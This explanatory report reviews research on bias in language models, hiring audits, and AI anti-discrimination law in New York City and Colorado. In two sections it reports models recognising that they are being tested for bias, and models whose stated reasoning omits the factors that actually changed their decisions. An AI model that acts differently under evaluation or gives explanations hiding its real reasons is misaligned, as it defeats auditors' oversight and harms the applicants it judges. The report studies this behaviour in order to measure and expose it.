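| Question set | Difference awareness, direct | Difference awareness, two steps | Contextual awareness, direct | Contextual awareness, two steps |
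|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33% | 52% | 39% | 48% |
| Offensive phrases | 24% | 53% | 87% | 85% |
| Affirmative action | 57% | 85% | 61% | 54% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% | 54% | 81% | 72% |

Difference awareness rose in every question set, which suggests that the models had some ability they were not using. The two-step method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, compared with direct answers and three other ways of prompting. But contextual awareness fell in three of the four sets, so part of the gain may come from the models distinguishing between groups more often, whether or not they should.

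Results from the first step support this doubt. Eight of the ten models decided in more than 96% of cases that a distinction was needed, though only half of the affirmative action questions require one. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newest models in the study, answered correctly in 44% of the cases where neither group needed help. With two steps, it did so in only 14%, and its overall accuracy on the set fell from 60% to 52%.

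The researchers then replaced the models' first-step decisions with the correct ones or with their opposites. In the set on harmful assumptions, average difference awareness was 53% with correct decisions and 50% with wrong ones. If the method worked mainly by helping a model decide when groups differ, wrong decisions should have lowered the score much more, as they did in the sets on affirmative action and cultural appropriation.

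Zhang and colleagues also examined the neurons, or individual computing units, of seven models whose weights are public. They changed only the first-step decision and recorded which neurons responded most. Switching off the 100 neurons per layer most associated with recognising a difference lowered difference awareness by 14 percentage points. Switching off the neurons associated with equal treatment made the models 20 points worse at recognising when to treat groups alike. Switching off random neurons had little effect. When the models answered directly, six of the seven relied more on the equal-treatment neurons in over 70% of cases.

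These experiments are good evidence that the two principles rely on partly different neurons. They are weaker evidence that models take a shortcut, because the researchers found the neurons by inserting a decision into the conversation, and some of those neurons may only be responding to that text. Not every model defaults to equal treatment. When asked directly about affirmative action, GPT-5.6 Luna singled out a group in 56% of the cases where the test's makers thought neither group needed help.

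Telling a model to be unbiased can still reduce its difference awareness. Zhang and colleagues had each model answer again using three prompts, some of which told it to avoid bias. GPT-5.6 Luna's average difference awareness fell from 77% to 25% on affirmative action and from 17% to 1% on harmful assumptions.

### Prejudice against a dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found that models can treat a group worse even when nobody names the group. They tested 12 versions of five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using tweets in African American English, a dialect that many black Americans speak. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream"; its standard English version begins "I am so happy".

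One part of the study used 2,019 such tweets, each paired with a standard English translation. The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of different adjectives. Because both versions had the same meaning, a consistent difference had to come from the dialect. Another part used tweets whose content differed between the two dialects, as real people's writing would, and the results were similar overall.

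The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty", and with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

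These percentages do not predict what would happen in a real trial, since no court decides a case from a tweet. But the gap shows that dialect can affect a model's decision even though it is not evidence of guilt. An employer might argue that a text in dialect reveals something about a person's formal writing, which matters in some jobs, but that would not explain the difference in convictions. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

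The same models often described black people favourably when the prompt mentioned race. Hofmann and colleagues examined this contrast by comparing GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 with human feedback, a common form of post-training in which people rate a model's answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05, but for speakers of the dialect it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03. Larger models also showed less open prejudice but more prejudice against the dialect, although they processed it better.

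This is some of the best evidence for the complaint that mitigation is cosmetic. Hofmann and colleagues think the cause is that developers remove openly racist text and train models to avoid open racism, but do not train them to treat African American English and standard English equally. Post-training may add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, often score standard English higher than African American English.

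In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models (Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4). The models rated the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits from 1 to 5. All three rated the standard English versions more favourably. The gap was about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations for articulateness, a medium-sized effect, but close to zero for determination. The articulateness gap may partly reflect what people usually mean by the word, but that explanation is less convincing for intelligence or aggression, where the models also favoured standard English.

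The gap generally grew when a model rated both versions of a tweet together. It grew by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3, but did not grow consistently for other versions of Llama. Naming the two dialects widened the gap further for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model. The two versions of a tweet differ in little except dialect, so the effect may be smaller when a model compares job applicants who differ in many ways.

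Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama to give each dialect tweet the same rating it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap shrank for half of the traits and grew for several others. When it rated them together, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Prompting the models to be fair sometimes worked better, but the effects varied with the wording and between runs.

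### Associations in models that pass

Bai and colleagues adapted a psychological test of the associations people make automatically. They gave a model a list of words such as "wedding" and "office" and told it to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is the share of Julia's words that are about home, plus the share of Ben's words that are about work, minus 1. If Julia gets five home words and two work words, and Ben gets the reverse, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means the model followed the stereotype for every word.

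In one study, researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes and found biased associations for 19 of the stereotypes. In one test, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". Part of this result may come from the ordinary use of "black" and "dark" to describe moods and events. The bias was weaker when the researchers used African or Arab names, and they found none with Asian or Hispanic names.

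They also gave the models decisions without an obvious right answer, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The models tended to follow stereotypes in these decisions too, including when matching people to jobs, though less strongly than in the word lists. The models favoured gay people over straight people, so the results did not always disadvantage a minority.

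Much of the bias disappeared when GPT-4 considered one person at a time. It agreed that a female student should study science in 91% of cases, and humanities in 100%. Like the dialect results, this suggests that testing a system on one person at a time can underestimate its bias when it ranks people.

Whether the word lists reveal anything harmful is debatable. A model has to put a name after every word, and with no other information, it is reasonable to choose by familiar association. Bai and colleagues want a model to keep some of these associations, because without any it might be unable to recognise a stereotype. They treat the word test as a warning sign. In GPT-4, a score one point higher was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group. But the model did both tasks in the same conversation, so its word list may have influenced its decision.

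The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 dialect tests covered three later models, but none was among the strongest available by the end of 2026. Current models may therefore have more or less of either bias.

### How much a good score proves

A near-perfect BBQ score is good evidence that a model will not use a familiar stereotype to fill in missing information when "unknown" is one of the choices. It is weak evidence about tasks that do not offer that choice, such as ranking two applicants, where a program has to put one of them first.

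A model that does well on one test may not do well on another. Wang and colleagues compared how their ten models ranked on BBQ, DiscrimEval and the new question sets. The correlations between the older tests and the new ones ranged from low to negative, so a buyer who chose the model with the best BBQ score might get one that was worse at recognising real differences. Once several models score above 95%, BBQ scores hardly distinguish them.

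The questions also reflect where they were written. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) warns that BBQ depends on American language and society, so developers cannot use it directly elsewhere. Researchers have written Spanish, Catalan and Korean versions with local stereotypes. The facts in a descriptive test can also go out of date. Wang and colleagues' legal questions reflect US law at the end of 2024, and a model that correctly applied a later change would be marked wrong.

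A fixed set of questions can test for only the biases its makers thought of. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that models can form new biases as they try out choices and adapt to the results. Developers would have to watch for these biases while the model is in use, because a test before launch could not include them.

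## Language models that screen job applicants

Most recent tests of language models that screen job applicants have found small preferences for women and black candidates, or none. Some have also found penalties for disabled and older candidates.

### How human employers behave

Economists measure hiring discrimination with correspondence experiments. They send employers applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually a name, and compare the responses. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names.

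Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that they found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of white names within the same employer. A minority of the companies accounted for much of the discrimination.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) uses a pooled analysis of 169 experiments in several countries as its human benchmark. In that analysis, black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than white applicants, disabled applicants received 41% fewer than applicants without a disability, and women received 4% more than men. The choice of benchmark matters because the experiment on large US companies implies that black applicants received only about 9% fewer positive responses than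 white applicants.

### A test across 177 occupations

Wang, Shen and Thaler tested 29 language models on jobs in 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates with different education, experience and skills. They made eight versions of each résumé, with a block of text stating whether the candidate was male or female, black or white, and disabled or not. A model read the job requirements and two résumés from different candidates, and chose one of the candidates. Each model made 70,800 choices.

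Because the researchers knew every candidate's qualifications, they could estimate how much weight a model gave to each characteristic:

log(chance of choosing A / chance of choosing B) = β × difference in group + weights × differences in qualifications + effect of order.

If two candidates differ only in sex, the model chooses the woman e^β times as often as the man. The 20 post-trained models gave these results:

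| Comparison between otherwise identical candidates | β | Ratio of choices (e^β) | Wins in 100 contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | +0.119 | 1.13 | 53 to 47 |
| Black against white | +0.079 | 1.08 | 52 to 48 |
| Disabled against not disabled | −0.066 | 0.94 | 48 to 52 |

Among otherwise identical candidates, the models chose women 13% more often than men, black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. None of these gaps would trigger the four-fifths warning, because even the largest gives an impact ratio of about 0.89, above the 0.8 threshold.

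The researchers compare the advantage for women to an extra year of education. By the same coefficients, it equals less than three months of work experience, because the models valued a year of experience much more than a year of education. Every post-trained model favoured women, and all but two favoured black candidates. Some models favoured candidates with disabilities, while others favoured those without.

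The models gave more credit for the same general skills when the candidate was female, black or disabled, but were harsher when a résumé showed no work experience. They chose disabled candidates about 7% less often when the résumé showed some work experience and about 11% less often when it showed none. Similarly, a human employer who knows little about a person may fall back on beliefs about the group, which economists call statistical discrimination. Wang, Shen and Thaler leave open whether the models' implicit beliefs about these groups are accurate.

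Compared with the human benchmark, the models' choices show a reversed racial gap, a smaller disability penalty and a larger advantage for women. The comparison is rough because employers in correspondence experiments can call back both applicants or neither, while the models had to choose one.

### How much post-training added

For ten of the post-trained models, the researchers could also test the base model the developer had started from. They report that post-training amplified the advantage for women by 396%. The coefficient was 0.0255 in the base models, and post-training added 0.1008, or 3.96 times as much. The percentage is large because the base coefficient was very small. In 100 contests between a man and a woman who are otherwise identical, the woman's wins rise only from 50.6 to 53.2.

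The base models hardly responded to anything in the résumés, including qualifications, and their choices were close to coin tosses. Post-training also raised the weight on every qualification by 235% to 352%. Dividing each group coefficient by the weight on a year of work experience shows how the preference changed relative to merit:

| Group | β in base models | Added by post-training | Worth in work experience, before | Worth in work experience, after |
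|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.026 | +0.101 | 3.3 months | 3.8 months |
| Black candidates | +0.019 | +0.077 | 2.4 months | 2.9 months |
| Disabled candidates | −0.035 | −0.053 | −4.4 months | −2.6 months |

By this measure, the advantages for women and black candidates grew only slightly, and the penalty for disabled candidates shrank. Much of the amplification may therefore come from post-training making the models more responsive to the text they are given. A disabled applicant's chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical rival still fell.

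Wang, Shen and Thaler examined 110,295 post-training examples about safety to find out why disability fared worst in Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with fully open training data. Gender came up in 5.8% of them, race in 5.1% and disability in 4.6%. The differences were larger among examples that advocated a group's equal standing, with 34% fewer for disability than for gender and 40% fewer than for race.

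The researchers also changed one candidate's stated group and measured how far the resulting change in the model's internal vectors pointed towards choosing that candidate. At the last layer, post-training shifted this measure by +0.27 for women and +0.44 for black candidates, but by −0.08 for disabled candidates.

The internal measurements show that the preference is present before the model answers, but not how it got there. The training data are a plausible explanation, though the evidence for this comes from three groups in one model family. To test it, researchers would have to add examples about disability to the training data, retrain the model and see whether the penalty disappeared.

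### Names, graduation dates and shared rejections

Real résumés rarely state a person's race, so *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) signalled race and sex by name, and age by graduation date. The study tested ten open models, each in a base and a post-trained version, on 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. Each model chose which of two applicants to interview. The researchers changed only the name and graduation date on one profile, and ran each comparison 20 times.

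| Change in the chance of an interview, in percentage points | Base models | Added by post-training | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black name instead of white name | −0.3 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| Female name instead of male name | +2.0 | +1.1 | +3.1 |
| Aged 45–58 instead of 22–35 | −2.1 | −3.6 | −5.7 |

Two models account for nearly all of the change on race. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 were about 7 points less likely to choose an applicant with a black name. Post-training brought both gaps close to zero, removing the bias against black applicants without overcorrecting. The change on age was more consistent, with eight of the ten models moving against older applicants.

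Part of the age penalty may reflect an inference about how quickly applicants advanced. The profiles gave one job title and no work history, so a senior engineer who graduated in 1996 may look like someone who took 30 years to reach a position that a younger applicant reached in eight. Many employers would draw the same inference, which many older workers would consider age discrimination.

Bone and colleagues focused on what happens when many employers use similar models. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. The share of excluded applicants rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the post-trained ones. Independent coin tosses would have excluded about 1%. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones.

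The models came to agree more, mostly about applicants' qualifications. Leaving aside group differences, the average correlation between two models' decisions rose by 0.38, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by 0.09. Models that agree an applicant is weak may be right, but they may also be making the same mistake. A good applicant whom one human employer overlooks can try another, but this helps less if both employers use software that makes the same mistake.

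Each profile faced only one rival, so the 17.3% does not mean that one applicant in six would find no job. The figure also depends heavily on the method. When Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate applicants one at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rose from under 1% to about half. The increase still appeared in both versions, and an audit of a single model would have missed it.

### What post-training has been shown to cause

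A base model and its post-trained version share the same design and original training text, so when they treat the same résumés differently, post-training as a whole must be the cause. Both studies therefore establish that post-training changed how these particular models respond to group membership. Both found that it moved the average slightly towards women and black candidates.

Bone and colleagues had intermediate versions of only one model, Olmo 3. Its penalty for older applicants rose from 5.1 points in the base model to 10.1 points after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate example answers, then fell slightly to 9.3 points. The weight the model gave to qualifications also increased most during supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning increased the age penalty in Olmo 3, but does not establish which part of post-training was responsible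 in the other models.

No one has shown that fairness training in particular created the preference for women and black candidates either. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training explains a change between generations of models. They gave each of 14 models details of real entry-level job postings and 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results could be due to chance given the number of tests.

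The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, and most later models favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points. But only one of the models dates from 2023, and successive models differ in their original training text as well as their post-training. A better test would be to train one base model twice, with and without the material on equality, and compare the results on the same applications.

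### Why the audits disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the studies' different units. Wang, Shen and Thaler's 13% advantage for women means that a woman wins about 53 of 100 contests against an identical man, which is 3 percentage points above an even chance. Bone and colleagues found an advantage of 3.1 points. For post-trained models, the two studies therefore nearly agree about sex, and they differ by about a point on race. They disagree more about base models, which already favoured women by 2 points in Bone and colleagues' test.

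Audit results also depend on how an application signals race. A model may not associate a name with any race, whereas a stated race is explicit. Models may also respond more favourably to an explicit label than to an indirect cue, as they did in the dialect experiments. An audit that uses stated labels could therefore underestimate bias against applicants who never mention their race.

Newer models may be less biased. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests, used only names to signal race and sex, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after they adjusted for the number of tests. In yes-or-no decisions, the gap between black and white candidates was 0.2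 percentage points. This is good evidence against a gap of several points in these models, although they used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models may recognise when they are being tested for bias. The models always gave equal ranks to four identical applications shown side by side under different names. When asked later what the request had been for, they called such comparisons a test of fairness or bias about 89% of the time. They also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, but an audit of this design can't detect one. When the applications differed in quality as well as name, the models said unprompted that they were in a fairness test only 2% of the time.

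The order of the applications also mattered. The first candidate listed gained about 0.11 places in a ranking of four, at least as much as any group gained or lost. An employer who always listed candidates alphabetically would give an advantage to people whose names start with A.

Earlier studies disagreed even about the direction of bias. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026), Wilson and Caliskan found in 2024 that résumé search systems favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons, with black men faring worst. Those systems match a résumé to a job by comparing numerical summaries of the two texts. Chatbots choose differently, so the result may not apply to them.

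An and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models scored black men lower and black women higher in tests on more than 360,000 randomised résumés. An audit that compared only black and white candidates could average out these effects and find almost no difference. Later papers describe the 2024 findings of Gaebler and colleagues differently. Vohra and Ravikiran cite the study as evidence of favouritism towards women and minorities, while Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, cite it as evidence that differences are insignificant.

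### Reasons that a model does not give

An employer who checks a model's explanations for bias may miss factors that affected its decisions but went unstated. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding such factors. A language model first reads some applications and proposes features that might matter. For each feature, it writes two versions of each application, one with more of the feature and one with less. The model under test decides on both. If its decisions differ more often than chance would explain, another model checks whether the feature appears in the stated reasoning.

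The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, they found that five models had an unstated preference for women and five had one for black-sounding names. Most of these preferences were 3 to 5 percentage points. One model also favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job description did not ask for it. Across the three tasks, every unstated preference about sex favoured women, and every one about race or ethnicity favoured the minority group.

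In one loan case, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason. The same debt-to-income ratio was described as disqualifying in one and as outweighed by other strengths in the other. A loan officer who read either explanation alone would probably have found it reasonable.

Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mentioned applicants' likely race far more often than the other models' reasoning did, so the system flagged fewer hidden biases in it. This makes its reasoning easier to check without making its decisions fairer. The hiring test used only one job, in software engineering, so it cannot show whether the preference for women would hold when hiring nurses or builders.

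### The wording of the advertisement

The text of a job advertisement can change which group a model prefers. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, had six small open models rate how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate of a stated sex or race. Half of the advertisements in the test on sex used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and the other half used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women scored 6.7 out of 10 for the first kind and 7.5 for the second, while men scored 6.9 and 7.1.

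For race, the researchers wrote two versions of 20 advertisements. One welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit".

| Average recommendation, from 1 to 10 | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi say that the "cultural fit" wording penalises candidates who are not white, because their scores fell furthest. But white candidates still had the lowest average, since the wording removed most, but not all, of the other groups' advantage. The researchers call the pattern under inclusive wording "prosocial overcorrection". Alternatively, the models may have followed an apparent request in the advertisement, which invited underrepresented candidates.

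When the models played job seekers instead, the "cultural fit" wording did reverse which group was more interested. Black personas rated their interest at 6.9 and white personas at 7.4, whereas black personas had given the higher ratings when the wording was inclusive. Real job seekers might react differently. All six models had eight billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may be less sensitive to such wording. Employers can still use the method to test several drafts of an advertisement on the same candidates before publishing it.

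### Instructions, hidden names and internal edits

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Anzenberg and colleagues combined this with another common remedy, removing names. They gave nine language models about 10,000 real applications from which software had deleted names and other personal details, and told the models in the prompt, in capital letters, not to judge candidates on protected attributes. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group still ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, depending on the model.

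GPT-4o gave passing scores to 77% of Asian applicants, 69% of white ones and 66% of black ones. Such gaps do not prove that the models discriminated, because the applicants were real people with different qualifications, and there were no matched pairs to separate the effect of race from that of experience. Some groups were also small, which makes the lowest ratio imprecise.

The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software. Eightfold's model did better, with a lowest ratio of 0.96. It was also more accurate, ranking a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language model. Candidates counted as successful if they reached at least the interview stage. If employers saw Eightfold's scores before making those decisions, the comparison would favour its model.

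Removing names from applications eliminates any bias that comes from the name alone, which is the only kind that most of these audits measure. Other signals remain, such as a graduation year, a women's college or a gap in employment. An employer could also delete graduation dates, but a long work history would still reveal a person's age.

The applicant's name has to be removed before any model reads the résumé. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million short summaries of résumés for someone else to assess. Almost none of the summaries repeated the applicant's name, but changing the name still altered the sentence judging how well the applicant suited the job. The factual sentences stayed largely the same. The differences did not consistently favour any group, but they made the outcome less predictable for everyone, which an audit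 of group averages would miss.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, concluded that bias mitigation works differently in realistic settings than in the usual tests. The biases they found were between 6% and 12%, according to Arcuschin and colleagues, and were smaller when the models reasoned before answering. Karvonen and Marks advise employers and developers to edit a model's internal representations rather than rely on prompts alone. For example, a developer could remove the direction in those representations that separates black-sounding from white-sounding names. Chand and colleagues made similar edits for gender.

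An edit removes information that the model would otherwise use, so it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) shows how strongly such edits can affect hiring. The researchers found a direction that represents a person's expertise and pushed three small models along it. One of them, Gemma-2-2B, normally approved 50% of candidates, but it approved 75% when they pushed it one way and 25% when they pushed it the other way. They also found that a person's stated race or sex could change this internal estimate of expertise even when the model's answers showed no difference.

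Editing a model to reduce one bias can increase another, so a developer who edits out race would have to test again for age and disability bias. An employer that rents a proprietary model usually cannot access the model's internal vectors, but it can check its own results by group or run matched applications through the system it uses, including its own prompts and advertisements.

Human review is a weak substitute for these checks. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with advice from a simulated AI that was biased toward some races. The participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

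### A correction or a new wrong?

Some people may welcome a model that prefers black candidates as a way to offset discrimination elsewhere in a person's career, because human employers have long preferred white candidates. Suppose a model passes 52 black candidates for every 48 equally qualified white ones. If interviewers then favoured white candidates as much as the large US companies did in the correspondence experiment, about 47 black candidates would succeed for every 48 white ones. With the larger gap from the pooled experiments, only about 35 black candidates would succeed, and the model's preference would be much too small to compensate.

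A related argument is that identical résumés may not show identical ability. Someone who built the same record despite worse schools or biased managers may be the stronger candidate. An employer who took this into account would be predicting performance more accurately, not making a moral adjustment. None of these audits can test the argument, because their candidates are invented and have no job performance to measure.

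The argument that these efforts overreach starts with the individual applicant. A white man who loses an interview because of his race or sex has suffered disparate treatment, and he may never have benefited from another employer's bias. Gao and colleagues share this view, holding that a systematic preference in either direction fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. In their audit, some models fail this requirement, while some of the newest meet it.

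The models' preferences are also a poor remedy for discrimination by human employers. Correspondence experiments measure an employer's first response to an application. If a model takes over that stage, the discrimination those experiments found may no longer be there to offset. A model also applies its preference at every company that uses it, including the many that did not discriminate. Women already received slightly more callbacks than men on average, so a preference for them widens an existing gap. Of the three groups, disabled applicants faced the largest penalty from human employers, yet the models in Wang, Shen and Thaler's test still penalized them.

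Supporters of positive action usually want an employer to identify a problem, choose a proportionate measure and take responsibility for it. Nobody has shown that a developer or employer chose these preferences, and the employer may not know about them. Someone who thinks black applicants deserve extra help therefore has reason to object to a model that favours them by accident, because the next version may stop doing so or favour someone else without anyone deciding on the change.

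## Laws against algorithmic discrimination in New York City and Colorado

A rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether a hiring program favored someone else because of a name or a graduation date. New York City has tried to expose such bias by making employers publish their programs' results for each demographic group. Colorado went further in 2024 by requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI, but repealed that duty before it took effect.

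### New York City's audit law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or classifies candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

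The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, although the figure might help a rejected applicant sue. The audit does not cover age or disability, even though older applicants faced the largest penalty in one recent test of hiring models.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a gap among the top candidates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The published ratio for women is 48/52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio among those interviewed is 6/14, or 0.43.

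Employers can often avoid the law by keeping a person involved, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. A recruiter who considers a score alongside a résumé and a cover letter can say that the score did not carry the most weight. The employer makes this judgement itself and does not have to publish it.

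For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that the law did not cover theirs, and an outsider cannot tell which. An employer with a poor ratio has more reason to decide that its tool is not covered, so the published audits may make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

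In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The city department responsible had received only two complaints about hiring tools. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters did not reach the right department. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well anyway, because candidates who receive no notice may not know that an employer used a tool.

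### Suing a software vendor

Applicants can also sue under ordinary discrimination law, which does not require them to show that a program made the final decision. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications. Mobley, a black man over 40 who reports having anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and been rejected each time.

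In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled in *Mobley v. Workday* that Workday could be liable as an agent of employers if those employers had handed over part of their screening to its software. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claims to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

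A single product may screen applicants for thousands of employers. Without the agency ruling, applicants would have to sue each employer separately, and each could say it did not know how the software worked.

### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado tried to prevent discrimination before anyone had to sue with Senate Bill 24-205. The law was the broadest AI law any state had enacted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. It covered any AI system that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services.

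Colorado's act required developers, who make AI systems, and deployers, who use them to make decisions, to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". It defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic, so a company could break the law without intending to discriminate.

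Developers had to tell deployers how they had tested a system for discrimination and what they had done to reduce it. They also had to publish a summary of how they managed the risks. If a developer learned that its system had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to inform the state attorney general. Deployers needed a risk management policy and had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, its data, the risks of discrimination and the steps taken against them. The penalty was $20,000 per violation.

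The duty of reasonable care did not require equal results across groups. A bank whose lending model approved applicants from one group at a lower rate could defend itself by showing that it had looked for the cause, tried to reduce the gap and kept the required records. But it could not know in advance how large a gap the attorney general would accept.

The most disputed part of the act was an exemption from its definition of algorithmic discrimination for using a system to expand "an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". This clearly allowed a company to use software to decide which colleges to visit in search of more black applicants. It was less clear whether a company could prefer black people when making the final selection. Expanding an applicant pool means getting more people to apply, but a bank may be able to expand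 its customer pool only by approving more loans.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 but objected that discrimination laws usually target intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results regardless of intent. The state later postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026. Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have to enforce the act, called it "really problematic".

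### The case brought by xAI and the Justice Department

On 9 April 2026 xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, asked a federal court to block the act. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) begins its free speech argument by describing how developers build a language model. They choose the training text, write or select examples of good answers, reward some responses over others and give the model standing instructions. For example, xAI instructs Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if the evidence supports them. xAI regards these choices as editorial decisions, like those of a newspaper. It argues that if Colorado made it change Grok to prevent unequal results, the state would be forcing it to express the state's views on race and fairness.

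xAI relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not make a web designer create websites for same-sex weddings. The comparison is reasonable when Grok answers a question about history or politics. It is weaker when Grok ranks job applicants, a use that xAI itself describes. The Supreme Court said in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring may require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, and that this does not turn the ban into a regulation of speech.

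The same model may be used both for hiring and for answering questions about politics, so a change meant for hiring could also affect its political answers. A developer could reduce this problem with separate instructions for business customers. xAI already has different rules for consumers and businesses. Its consumer terms prohibit high-stakes automated decisions about matters such as jobs and credit, while its business terms do not expressly prohibit them.

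xAI also argues that the act is unconstitutionally vague, because it does not adequately define "algorithmic discrimination", "historical discrimination" or "high-risk artificial intelligence system". The uncertainty about customer pools supports this objection. A company also could not be sure whether a programme for poor white applicants from former mining towns would count as redressing historical discrimination. The company's other claims include one that the act regulates business outside Colorado, since it would apply wherever a system affected even one Colorado resident.

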